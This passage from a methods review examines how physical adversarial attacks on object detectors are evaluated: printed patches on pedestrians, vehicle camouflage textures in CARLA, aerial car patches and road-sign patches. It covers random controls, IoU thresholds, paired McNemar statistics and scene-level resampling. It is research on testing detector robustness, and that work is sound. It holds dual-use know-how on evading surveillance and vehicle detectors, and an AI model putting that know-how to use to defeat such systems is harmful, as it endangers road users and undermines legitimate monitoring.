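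The classifier results do not show how often a detector would miss an object, but later work on detectors is consistent with them. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person with no adversarial pattern at three distances, eight angles and three camera heights, in four kinds of light. At night, with the camera 1.8 m high and the person 5 m away, Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 1.0 at an angle of 0° and 0.55 when the person stood side-on. In the morning and afternoon, its confidence never fell below 0.99. YOLOv3 was less stable, and in the laboratory, with a low camera 2.5 m away, its average confidence fell from 0.89 at 0° to zero in both side views.

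When the detection threshold is 0.5, an object detected with a confidence of 0.55 will be missed after only a small drop in confidence. A pattern could therefore seem strong just because the attack images include more side views than the control images. Camera height should also match, because *ACTIVE* found that the camera's upward or downward tilt affected attack results more than other changes in camera position.

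Averaging over different set-ups can create a gap between patterns where none exists. Suppose recall is 90% from a low camera and 50% from a high one, whichever pattern the person wears. If 80% of the control images come from the low camera and 80% of the attack images from the high one, recall is 82% with the control and 58% with the attack. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of cameras. *AdvSerial* (2026), which tests attacks on pedestrian detectors, averages results from indoor cameras at 3 m and outdoor cameras at 5 m, after a preliminary analysis found no significant difference in attack success rate between them. Such averaging is safe if every pattern has the same share of images from each camera.

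### Inside the camera

Before a camera saves a picture, it reduces noise, corrects colours and usually sharpens edges. Wei and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones, taking 20 images of each pattern with each device. The patch from Thys and colleagues had an attack success rate of 35% on the Canon camera, 20% on three other devices, 10% on a Redmi phone and 0% on an iPhone. A patch of random noise had a success rate of 0% on all six devices.

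The 35% on the Canon is seven images out of 20. A difference of seven images against none would be unlikely to happen by chance if the images were independent, but they came from four sessions of five images each, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The difference between 10% and 20% is two images and could well be chance.

Some patterns seem to depend much less on the camera. Wei and colleagues simulated camera processing while optimising their own patch, which reached between 90% and 100% on all six devices. The patch that Cheng and colleagues optimised with their distance simulation had ASRs of 74%, 68% and 72% on three phones. A comparison on a single camera may therefore favour the pattern that suits that camera.

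Camera processing also affects controls. In a digital test, changing one simulated camera setting raised the ASR of random noise from 7.3% to 14.9% and that of the patch from Thys and colleagues from 19.7% to 38.3%. The gap between the patch and the noise was 12 points under the original setting and 23 under the new one. Comparing the patch under the new setting with the noise under the original one would give a gap of 31 points.

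A camera with automatic settings may react to the pattern, for example by darkening the whole picture when a large white patch appears. Locking exposure and white balance prevents this. If the test is meant to show how a real surveillance camera would behave, it makes more sense to leave the automatic settings on for every pattern, because the camera's reaction is then part of the pattern's effect.

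File compression can also affect results. Wei and colleagues tried JPEG compression as a defence against a version of their patch optimised without the camera simulation. The compression raised the patch's ASR in real photographs from 70.0% to 90.8%, but barely changed AP in the digital test, from 52.8% to 52.7%.

### Resizing and the detector's weights

Most detectors shrink a photograph before they analyse it. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the patch in it is 200 pixels wide, the patch shrinks to 32 pixels for a detector with an input width of 640, and to 21 pixels for an input width of 416. Cropping the photograph around the person first would keep more of the patch's detail, but it would also make the person larger and probably easier to detect. Both sets of images therefore need the same crop, the same input size and the same treatment of images that are not square, which some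 software stretches and other software pads with blank borders.

A detector's name does not identify its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a control score from one copy of YOLOv5 cannot replace a control score from another. Wei and colleagues retrained a YOLOv5 detector on images that contained their patches. Its AP on ordinary images fell only from 85.0% to 84.6%, but the ASR of their best patch in real photographs fell from 95.8% to 0%. YOLOv5 also comes in several sizes. Bagley and colleagues pasted the patch from Thys and colleagues into photographs and measured an AP of 34.55% on the smallest version and 80.65% on the largest.

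### Thresholds

Changing only the overlap threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Yan and colleagues counted a person as missed if no person box with confidence above 0.5 overlapped the true box by at least a set IoU, and they reported the ASR at four IoU thresholds. The table gives their results on Faster R-CNN for their own texture and three older designs: AdvTexture, a repeating cloth pattern; UV-Attack, a texture optimised on 3D models of moving people; and the repeated patch from Thys and colleagues.

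| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFACamou | 93.10% | 93.02% | 93.34% | 93.18% |
| UV-Attack | 43.96% | 43.28% | 45.42% | 46.60% |
| AdvTexture | 8.12% | 12.08% | 37.22% | 62.20% |
| Repeated patch | 2.70% | 2.70% | 3.50% | 2.72% |

At an overlap threshold of 0.1, UV-Attack is 31 points ahead of AdvTexture, but at 0.5, AdvTexture is about 16 points ahead. With AdvTexture, the detector usually still draws a person box that touches the wearer, but it often fits badly. According to Cheng and colleagues, this can happen when shapes in a pattern resemble small people and the detector draws boxes around those shapes even when it misses the wearer. Whether such a box counts as a detection depends on the threshold.

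The results also show roughly how much the ASR varies by chance. For a fixed set of boxes, raising the IoU threshold can only turn detections into misses, so the ASR cannot fall. Yet the repeated patch's ASR drops from 3.50% to 2.72%, and the VFACamou texture's ASR on YOLOv8 drops from 68.76% to 66.84%. The columns probably come from separate test runs with different random poses or views. Differences of one or two points between attacks in these results are therefore too small to interpret, but AdvTexture's 54-point rise is large enough.

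A change of scoring rule can also make an attack seem to fail in the real world. In the digital test by Wei and colleagues, which used an IoU threshold of 0.6, an older attack called T-SEA had an ASR of 44.5%. In their photographs its ASR never exceeded 5%, but there they counted a person as detected even if the box covered only half the body. T-SEA tends to produce many partial boxes, which they give as the reason for its poor result, so the fall from 44.5% does not measure how much printing weakened the patch. The partial boxes also explain why, in the digital test, T-SEA lowered AP to 21.2% while their own patch lowered it only to 37.7%, even though T-SEA had the lower ASR.

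The confidence threshold can hide the effect of a control. When Cheng and colleagues tested clothes from the front and back at a threshold of 0.5, both random and ordinary clothes had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. Averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR was 9% for the random clothes and 3% for the ordinary ones.

*AdvSerial* states its full rule for physical tests: a detection fails if the class is wrong, the confidence is 0.5 or lower, or the IoU is 0.5 or lower. Researchers should fix such a rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick the threshold at which their own pattern looks best. Reporting several thresholds, as Yan and colleagues do, lets readers check how much the results depend on the threshold.

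### Pairing the views

Matched views also make the statistics more precise if the analysis keeps each pair of results together. For example, a detector might analyse 200 views, each once with the control and once with the optimised pattern, which gives 200 pairs of results.

| | Detected with optimised pattern | Missed with optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected with control** | 100 | 50 |
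| **Missed with control** | 10 | 40 |

Recall is 150/200, or 75%, with the control and 110/200, or 55%, with the optimised pattern. The pattern-specific drop is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary across repeats of the test with new views, depends on whether the calculation uses the pairing.

An analysis that ignores the pairing treats the results as two separate samples of 200:

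$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

The paired calculation uses the number of views detected only with the control (*b* = 50), the number detected only with the optimised pattern (*c* = 10), and the total number of views (*n* = 200):

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{52}}{200} \approx 0.036$$

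Pairing reduces the standard error from 4.7 points to 3.6 because it removes the variation between views that are easy or hard whichever pattern the object carries. An unpaired test would need about 335 views of each pattern to be equally precise.

The McNemar test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a gap like this could be chance. It ignores the 140 views in which both patterns had the same result. If the patterns were equally effective, each of the other 60 views would be equally likely to favour either one, so about 30 should fall on each side. The test statistic is

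$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{40^2}{60} \approx 26.7.$$

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. When *b* and *c* are small, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for a series of coin tosses.

Like the conditional ASR, the test requires a record for each view, and the views must match. When Bagley and colleagues filmed real people with two different patches, they warned against comparing the scores frame by frame, because the poses were only approximately the same with each patch.

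### Video frames and scenes

Both standard errors assume that the 200 views are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. At 30 frames per second, a person barely moves between frames and the light and background stay almost the same, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Filming for twice as long in the same place doubles the number of frames but adds little new information.

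Suppose that the 200 views come from 20 scenes with ten views each, and that the difference between the two patterns has a correlation of 0.5 between views of the same scene. This correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated drop by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 views carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the paired standard error rises from 3.6 to 8.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop widens from 13–27 points to 3–37.

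Researchers rarely know this correlation, but they don't need to estimate it if they resample whole scenes. A program draws 20 scenes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every view of each chosen scene with both patterns. It then calculates the pattern-specific drop and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for the similarity of views within a scene. Resampling single frames would treat views of the same scene as independent and make the interval too narrow.

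The method needs a reasonable number of scenes, and many physical tests have very few. Zhong and colleagues reported that their shadow fooled a classifier in all 220 frames of an outdoor video, but the video showed one sign during one approach. Yan and colleagues calculated their filmed ASR as the share of frames in which the detector missed one person in printed clothes. Cheng and colleagues did better, with three trials, each with a new person and place. They took about 30 images at each of seven distances in every trial, or roughly 630 images per pattern, but three trials are still too few for resampling because they allow only ten different combinations.

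### Several controls and several optimised patterns

Random controls vary in strength, and so do the patterns that an algorithm produces from different random starting points. Testing a single pattern in more scenes does not correct for this variation. The number of patterns needed depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that one particular printed patch works needs several random controls but only that patch, but one who wants to show that one algorithm produces better patches than another has to run both algorithms several times.

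Suppose that five random controls leave a detector with recall of 78%, 81%, 74%, 80% and 62%, while patches from five runs of an algorithm leave it with 15%, 22%, 35%, 18% and 40%. The averages are 75% and 26%, so the average pattern-specific drop is 49 points. The variation between patterns gives this drop a standard error of about 6 points, which testing each pattern on more images would not reduce. A researcher who had made only one pattern of each kind could have reported any drop from 22 to 66 points.

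The patches that Bagley and colleagues tested digitally show why this matters when two algorithms are close. A patch from Thys and colleagues left YOLOv2 with an AP of 24.97%. Bagley and colleagues made a second patch by the same method, but without the penalty on unprintable colours, and it left an AP of 44.60%. The missing penalty may explain the difference, or the second run may have gone worse by chance. Their own two patches left APs of 22.23% and 16.28%, so the first beat the patch from Thys and colleagues by less than 3 points. Without repeated runs, a difference that small is weak evidence about which method is better.

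Their two patches also came from a search over up to 216 combinations of settings: 36 numbers of colour clusters, three values of another setting, and versions with and without the penalty on total variation. The best of many patches has an advantage over a single rival patch or a single random control. Giving both methods the same number of attempts, and choosing each method's best patch on images outside the final test, removes that advantage. Bagley and colleagues also fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A fixed seed lets others repeat a run exactly, but measuring how much the results vary requires runs with different seeds.

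## Experiments that paste patches into photographs

Software can paste a control patch and an optimised patch into copies of the same photograph, at the same size and position. The scene, pose, light and camera then match exactly, which is hard to achieve with printed patches. Researchers still use this method widely because it is cheap. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), for example, describes a set of 94,000 test images made by pasting 94 patches into two public collections of photographs.

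A typical test begins by running the detector on the unmodified photographs. A program then scales a patch to fit each person's box, pastes it over the middle of the box and runs the detector again. It does this once with the optimised patch and once with the control.

The optimised patch and the control are pasted into the same photographs, but they may not be pasted in the same way. Thys and colleagues rotated each patch by up to 20 degrees and randomly changed its size, brightness and contrast, both during optimisation and in the final test. If the program draws new random numbers for the control, the noise patch may be larger than the optimised patch in one photograph and smaller in the next. Such differences roughly cancel out over many photographs, but a fixed random seed avoids them. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses a fixed seed, so its test images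 differ only in the content of the patches.

### Pedestrians

In 2019, Thys and colleagues optimised a patch that targeted only the class score and was weaker than their best patch. It lowered YOLOv2's recall by 22 percentage points, to 77.58%. Their control, a noise patch, lowered recall by 13 points, or 57% as much. Without the control, the class-score patch would look like a modest success, but it was less than 10 points better than noise.

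Bagley and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight detectors. Like Thys and colleagues, they used the test photographs from INRIA Person, a public collection of pedestrian pictures, but they measured AP instead of recall. The table shows their results for a random patch and for the patch from Thys and colleagues, which was made for YOLOv2. The last column is the covering drop divided by the total drop.

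| Detector | AP, random patch | AP, optimised patch | Covering drop (points) | Pattern-specific drop (points) | Covering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23% | 24.97% | 7.8 | 67.3 | 10% |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89% | 34.55% | 8.1 | 57.3 | 12% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75% | 33.25% | 6.3 | 60.5 | 9% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69% | 74.14% | 3.3 | 22.6 | 13% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45% | 75.29% | 13.6 | 11.2 | 55% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40% | 80.65% | 11.6 | 7.8 | 60% |
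| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 5.5 | 22.0 | 20% |
| DETR | 77.68% | 51.22% | 22.3 | 26.5 | 46% |

The clean AP is 100% for every detector because Bagley and colleagues, like Thys and colleagues, used each detector's own clean output as the list of true boxes. A poor detector therefore gets the same clean score as a good one, and each row of the table may be based on a slightly different set of people.

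On YOLOv2, the random patch accounts for only a tenth of the total drop in AP, so nearly all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. On DETR, a detector that uses a transformer network, the random patch accounts for almost half of the total, and it lowered AP more than it did on any other detector. The random patch's share is even higher on YOLOv5x because the optimised patch hardly works on that detector. The total drop is therefore small, and the moderate drop from covering alone makes up most of it.

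Subtracting the control also changes how well the patch seems to transfer to other detectors. AP with the optimised patch is 21 points lower on DETR than on Faster R-CNN, but the pattern-specific drops differ by less than 5 points. For one of Bagley and colleagues' own patches, subtracting the control reverses which detector looks more vulnerable. AP was lower on DETR (48.89%) than on YOLOv5m (62.36%), but the pattern-specific drop was larger on YOLOv5m (34 points) than on DETR (29 points).

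It is unclear why the random patch harmed DETR's detection so much. The detector may depend more on the middle of the body, where the patch goes. It may also have detected more small or partly hidden people in the clean photographs, whom any patch could easily hide. Using one hand-marked list of people for all eight detectors would help separate these explanations.

### Different scores for the same control

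Thys and colleagues measured 87.14% with random noise on YOLOv2, while Bagley and colleagues measured 92.23% on the same detector and test set. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the first figure is recall at a threshold of 0.4 and the second is AP, which also counts boxes below that threshold.

Two other results for noise on YOLOv2 with the INRIA photographs are more than 20 points below the one from Bagley and colleagues. *T-SEA* (2022) reports an mAP of 70.67%, and *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.30%. The choice of metric cannot explain the gap, because both tests measure detection of people only, which makes mAP the same as AP.

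Patch size is one possible cause. Liu and colleagues scaled their patches to 0.25 of the person's box, whereas *T-SEA* gives 0.2 as the scale in the original method by Thys and colleagues. Another possible cause is the confidence threshold for including a box in the list of true boxes. Suppose that without a patch, a detector finds ten people with a confidence of 0.9 and four with a confidence of 0.3, and a noise patch hides only the last four. Recall with the noise patch is 100% if the list includes every box above 0.5, but 71% if it includes every box above 0.2. The random patterns may also differ in strength.

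*T-SEA* and Bagley and colleagues both tested the method of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, using each detector's clean output as the list of true boxes. They report very different total drops but similar pattern-specific drops.

| Detector and test | AP, noise | AP, optimised patch | Total drop (points) | Pattern-specific drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, Bagley and colleagues | 92.23% | 24.97% | 75.0 | 67.3 |
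| YOLOv2, *T-SEA* | 70.67% | 5.66% | 94.3 | 65.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Bagley and colleagues | 94.54% | 72.55% | 27.5 | 22.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, *T-SEA* | 63.41% | 39.27% | 60.7 | 24.1 |

The total drops differ by 19 points on YOLOv2 and 33 on Faster R-CNN, while the pattern-specific drops differ by about 2 points on each. This would happen if a larger patch, or a longer list of faint detections, lowered the noise score and the attack score by similar amounts. Two detectors are too few to establish a rule, and the close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the pattern-specific drop is safer to compare across papers. The covering share is much less stable, at 20% in one test of Faster R-CNN and 60% in the other.

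*T-SEA* also tested plain grey and white patches. On each of its eight detectors, the grey, white and noise scores were within 3.5 points of one another, and the noise score was never the lowest. Shrinking had probably turned the fine noise almost grey, so these noise controls are weak evidence about whether bold random shapes would hide people.

For weaker attacks, even a small difference between controls matters. On Faster R-CNN, Liu and colleagues measured an mAP of 85.02% with a noise patch and 78.48% with a plain grey one. With a camouflage-coloured patch optimised for YOLOv2, mAP was 73.53%, about 11 points lower than with noise but only about 5 points lower than with grey.

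*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* avoids the artificial clean score by using boxes that people drew for the COCO photographs. Its YOLOv10 detector had a clean AP of 0.59, averaged over ten IoU thresholds. Patches in 11 shades of grey lowered it to 0.52. In the simplest of four experiments, the strongest group of optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.16, so covering alone accounts for about 30% of the total drop. The effect on a patched person is probably larger than these figures suggest, because only about half of the people had a patch.

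Adversarial training, a defence that retrains the detector on images with patches, raised AP with the grey patches from 0.52 to 0.54 in one of the paper's experiments. The detector had become slightly better at finding partly covered people, regardless of any resistance it gained to the optimised patterns. A retrained detector therefore needs its own control score.

### Cars seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, pasted patches onto photographs of cars before they printed any. They photographed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. One design had a patch representing a 1,189 by 841 mm sheet on the car's roof. Another had three strips, each 3.2 m long, on the ground around the car.

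Instead of counting missed cars, they measured the average fall in objectness, which they call the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If *s* is the objectness of a car in the clean photograph and *ŝ* is its objectness after pasting, then

$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_j}\sum_{l=1}^{E_j}\frac{s_{jl}-\hat{s}_{jl}}{s_{jl}},$$

where *N* is the number of photographs and *E*<sub>j</sub> is the number of cars that the detector found in clean photograph *j*. A car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 has a reduction of 67%. The calculation includes only cars that scored at least 0.5 in the clean photograph, and Du and colleagues removed false detections by hand. After pasting, they accepted boxes with scores close to zero, so that they could still match a box to each car.

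| Scene and position | AORR, random pattern | AORR, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Car park, roof | 51.3% | 87.8% |
| Side street, roof | 29.0% | 71.2% |
| Side street, strips around car | 22.0% | 81.4% |

In the car park, the random pattern produced 58% of the optimised pattern's reduction. On the side street, the random roof patch produced 41% of its optimised counterpart's reduction, and the random strips produced 27%. The random strips lowered objectness by 22% even though they lay on the ground and were not meant to cover the car. The detector evidently uses the road around a car as well as the car, so "covering drop" is a poor name for the effect of a control placed beside an object.

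The same average reduction in score (AORR) can leave different numbers of cars undetected. Suppose every car starts with a score of 0.95 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A patch that halves every score makes the system miss all the cars, while a patch that cuts half of the scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged makes it miss only half of the cars. AORR is 50% in both cases.

Du and colleagues also added simulated weather, such as rain, fog and snow, to the test images. In the car park, this reduced AORR from 87.8% to 76.8% with the optimised roof patch and from 51.3% to 29.4% with the random pattern, so the gap between the two grew from 37 points to 47. The optimised patch's results alone suggest that bad weather weakens the attack, but the comparison shows that the weather reduced the general effect of putting something on the roof, not the advantage of the optimised pattern.

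*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports mAP as well as AORR for the side street, where the clean mAP was 56.22%. The paper uses the same scene as Du and colleagues, and its AORR for the random roof patch, 29.06%, is almost identical to theirs. It is therefore more a repeat of their test than independent evidence from a new place. It adds a third arrangement, with strips on only two sides of the car.

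| Position | mAP, random | mAP, optimised | Control's share of mAP drop | Control's share of AORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01% | 5.98% | 72% | 40% |
| Three strips around car | 27.28% | 7.46% | 59% | 24% |
| Two strips beside car | 39.65% | 10.85% | 37% | 23% |

The paper concludes that the optimised patterns are the main cause of the lost performance. Both metrics support this conclusion for the two strips, but only objectness supports it for the roof patch and the three strips.

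On the roof, the optimised patch still removed 70% of the mAP that the random one had left. For each arrangement of strips, the optimised pattern removed 73% of what its random counterpart had left. Optimisation was therefore about equally effective in all three positions, and the control's share of the drop varied mainly because the random patterns lowered mAP by different amounts.

The two metrics disagree because AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their absolute size. If a patch halves the score of every box, true or false, AORR is 50% but AP does not change, provided that the evaluation keeps the weaker boxes. So a 29% fall in average objectness cannot by itself explain why the random roof patch removed almost two-thirds of mAP. The patch may also have pushed the scores of real cars below those of false detections, made boxes fit badly or created new false boxes,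 which AORR ignores.

The disagreement also affects the paper's advice on how to make patches. Patches optimised with simulated weather had lower AORR than those optimised without it, and the paper concludes that simulating weather did not help. But the patches optimised with weather were stronger by mAP in all three positions, whether or not the test images included weather.

### Road signs with matched pose and lighting

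If a program pastes the same bright patch into a sunny photograph and a dark one, the patch in the dark photograph is brighter than a real patch could be in that scene. Random changes in brightness do not fix this, because they do not depend on the light in the photograph. The comparison with a control can still be fair, since both patterns are too bright, but both may disrupt the detector more than they would outdoors.

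Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to correct this in *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. A program finds each sign's outline and fits a polygon or an ellipse to it. It then uses four points on the fitted shape to tilt and stretch the patch to match the sign's angle to the camera. This reduces the errors of flat overlays at oblique angles. Triangular signs have only three usable points, so the program uses a simpler correction for them. People checked the results and fixed mistakes.

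The lighting correction multiplies each pixel value *P* of the patch by a contrast factor *α* and adds a brightness *β*:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta.$$

The program sets *β* to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, which represents the dark part of the sign, and *α* to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 80th percentile is 0.4 and the 20th is 0.1 on a shaded sign, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1. A white patch pixel with a value of 1 then becomes 0.4, which is grey, and a black one becomes 0.1. The program corrects the patch's lighting, then its perspective, and then blends its edges into the sign.

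To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs, one in each pair with a real patch and one without, and tried to reproduce the patched photographs. The perspective correction reduced the error in the position of the patch's corners by about a third compared with simple shifting and scaling. After the lighting correction, pixel values were typically off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures measure how closely the pasted patches resembled real ones, but not whether a detector would respond to both in the same way.

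They then compared the photographs with a simpler test that pastes one drawing of each type of sign onto street scenes and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The ASR here is the share of signs that the detector recognised without a patch but missed or misclassified with one.

| Patch size | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
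| 10 × 10 inches | Photographed | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Photographed | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

With the small patch, the attack success rate (ASR) was roughly twice as high in the simpler test. That test was also unreliable for identifying the most vulnerable types of sign, since their ranking by ASR changed between drawn and photographed signs.

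Unrealistic pasting explains only part of the gap. Hingun and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each test, and drawn signs are easier to attack even with perfect rendering. A patch for drawn signs has to work on only one picture of each type of sign, whereas a patch for photographed signs has to work on many real signs that differ in wear, angle and light.

A second experiment isolates the effect of lighting better, because it uses the same photographs and changes only the rendering. Without the lighting correction, mAP under attack was 17 points lower on YOLOF and 15 points lower on Faster R-CNN. Changing the perspective method had a smaller effect. This is good evidence that pasting patches without correcting for lighting exaggerates the total drop, at least for road signs.

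The main results compare optimised patches only with unpatched signs, so they do not show how much unrealistic lighting exaggerates the drop in mAP caused by the pattern itself. An unnaturally bright random patch might also lower mAP by many points. If it did, correcting the light would mostly reduce the drop caused by covering the sign and leave the optimised pattern's advantage over a random one largely unchanged.

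The missing control matters most for the largest patch. Its two rectangles cover 400 square inches, which is about 37% of a standard stop sign 36 inches wide. Over half of the signs in the simpler version of the benchmark are round, with an assumed width of 750 mm, and the rectangles cover about 58% of each one. A plain white patch of that size might hide many signs without any optimisation. The true shares vary because the photographs come from around the world, while the benchmark assigns one standard American size to each type of sign.

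A random control could also explain an odd result with adversarial training. After Hingun and colleagues trained DINO on signs with patches, it missed 9.4% of unpatched signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small optimised patch. They suspect that the model overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned that a patch indicates a road sign, a risk that *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* also describes for detecting people. If random patches also made the signs easier to find, the detector would have learned to look for patches in general, and if only optimised ones did, it would have learned something about their patterns.

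## Experiments that render textured vehicles in simulators

A simulator extends the pasting test to curved surfaces. It applies a texture to a 3D model and computes how the model would look from any camera position, with the scene's light and shadows. A researcher can then change only the texture and keep the rest of the scene the same. Most of these experiments use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4, which is software for making video games.

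The experiments from 2020 to 2024 are outdated as a guide to how vulnerable detectors are, because they mostly attack models such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which have newer successors. They are still useful for studying controls, since several of them test random or naive textures from the same views as the optimised ones.

### Wrapping a pattern around a car

The texture coordinates of a 3D car form a UV map, which assigns one region of a flat image to the bonnet, another to the left door, and so on. A designer can use the map to place each shape precisely, but the finished image fits only one model of car.

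World-aligned mapping does not use the UV map and covers the car with copies of one square pattern. *ACTIVE* uses a version called triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions. For each point on the surface, the program finds which direction the surface faces most directly and uses the point's other two coordinates to look up a colour. If the pattern is 1 m wide, a point on the roof that is 2.3 m along and 1.6 m across takes the colour found 0.3 m along and 0.6 m across the square. The same pattern then fits any vehicle, although *TACO* points out that its proportions change on strongly curved surfaces.

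The camera then moves through a set of positions. *ACTIVE* combined five car models, 20 places, four ranges of distance between 5 and 15 m, three ranges of camera tilt and 12 ranges of angle around the car, for a total of 14,400 images per texture. The program chose the exact position at random within each range. The views match perfectly only if the program used the same random positions for every texture, but any differences should roughly cancel out over so many images.

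### Optimising in one renderer and testing in another

Improving a texture efficiently requires knowing how a small colour change at each point would alter the detector's score. Unreal Engine does not provide this information, so an attacker can either search by trial and error or optimise the texture in a differentiable renderer, which does provide it, and then move the texture to Unreal Engine for the test. If the two programs render the texture differently, the attack may be less effective in Unreal Engine.

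*ACTIVE* measured this loss for four attacks on YOLOv3. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) paints parts of the car and the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) paints all of it, both through a UV map. The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA) and the ACTIVE texture repeat a square pattern.

| Texture | AP in the attack's own renderer | AP in Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55% | 96.09% |
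| FCA | 52.05% | 92.28% |
| DTA | 16.91% | 41.95% |
| ACTIVE | 1.28% | 7.29% |

In Unreal Engine, the ordinary car had an AP of 99.57%, and the FCA texture lowered it by only 7 points. *ACTIVE* attributes the failure of DAS and FCA to reflections from the metallic paint, which the renderer used by those two methods cannot draw.

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, criticise both ways of mapping as earlier attacks used them. In their view, the renderer behind DAS and FCA places the texture accurately but leaves out shadows, fog and the colour of the light. The renderers behind DTA and ACTIVE include those effects but project the pattern differently in optimisation than in testing. RAUCA's renderer uses a UV map and adds a neural network that extracts the light and weather from a simulator image of the car. The network produces two maps, and the program multiplies the image of the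 painted car by one and adds the other.

Zhou and colleagues then optimised textures with and without this network. With the plain renderer, AP on YOLOv3 was 60% when all the training images had the same weather and 64% when they covered 16 combinations of sun and fog. These textures were about as weak as a random one, which left an AP of 62.3% in the main test. Varied weather strengthened the attack only with the new renderer, which could draw the weather on the car. With that renderer, AP was 42% when the weather was the same throughout and 30% when it varied.

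*TACO* does something similar with Unreal Engine 5. Its network also receives an image of the truck in plain grey, which shows where the shadows fall. The paper used this network to render the rival textures too, so the comparison seems to use the same renderer that helped create the TACO texture. The network imitates Unreal Engine closely, but the ACTIVE texture's AP rose by 6 points in the real engine, and the TACO texture might also weaken there.

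### How the drawing of a random pattern changes its effect

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) showed that a random control pattern on a car can be almost harmless or highly disruptive, depending on how the software enlarges it. The researchers had no differentiable renderer and searched for a texture by trial and error. To keep the search manageable, they used a pattern of only 16 by 16 coloured pixels, while the car's texture file measured 2,048 by 2,048.

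They filled the file in two ways. Smooth resizing stretches the small pattern over the whole file and blends neighbouring colours into soft patches. Their "enlarge-and-repeat" method turns each pixel into a sharp-edged square block, then tiles the file with copies of the result.

The detector was Light-Head R-CNN, a two-stage model. For each of 96 views (24 angles at each of four distances), Wu and colleagues recorded the highest confidence of any box labelled as a car. The random scores come from 100 random patterns.

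| Texture | Mean confidence | Share of views with a car detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black paint | 0.89 | 91% |
| Random, resized smoothly | 0.85 | 88% |
| Random, enlarged and repeated | 0.56 | 57% |
| Found by search, enlarged and repeated | 0.43 | 39% |

The smooth random pattern lowered the mean confidence by 0.04. Drawing random patterns as sharp, repeated blocks lowered it by another 0.29, and the search lowered it by a further 0.13. Changing how the random patterns were drawn therefore had more than twice the effect of the search. It also had a larger effect on the detected views, 31 points compared with 18 for the search.

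Using the smooth pattern as the control would give a pattern-specific drop of 0.42, instead of 0.13 with the sharp control. The sharp control is the right one here because the searched pattern also consists of sharp, repeated blocks. Wu and colleagues suggest that cars with smooth patterns are easier to recognise because the patterns look more like normal car paint.

They also varied the size of the blocks.

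| Width of each block (texture pixels) | Copies of the pattern | Mean confidence, random | Mean confidence, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

If the smooth pattern also started from 16 by 16 pixels, the first row separates the effect of sharp edges from the effect of repetition. Sharp edges alone lowered the confidence from 0.85 to 0.73, and smaller, repeated blocks lowered it further, to 0.56. Random blocks 32 pixels wide did as well as searched blocks 64 pixels wide and better than searched blocks 128 pixels wide. An attack with well-chosen blocks could therefore beat a random control with badly chosen ones even if its search achieved nothing.

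Part of the search's gain may also come from selection, because the search started from the best of 100 random patterns, while the control score represents the whole set. If the mean confidence varied between random patterns with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 would typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, at around 0.43, which is the score the search reached. The real spread may have been much smaller, but without the score of the best random pattern it is hard to tell how much the later steps of the search added.

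### Random and naive textures on cars

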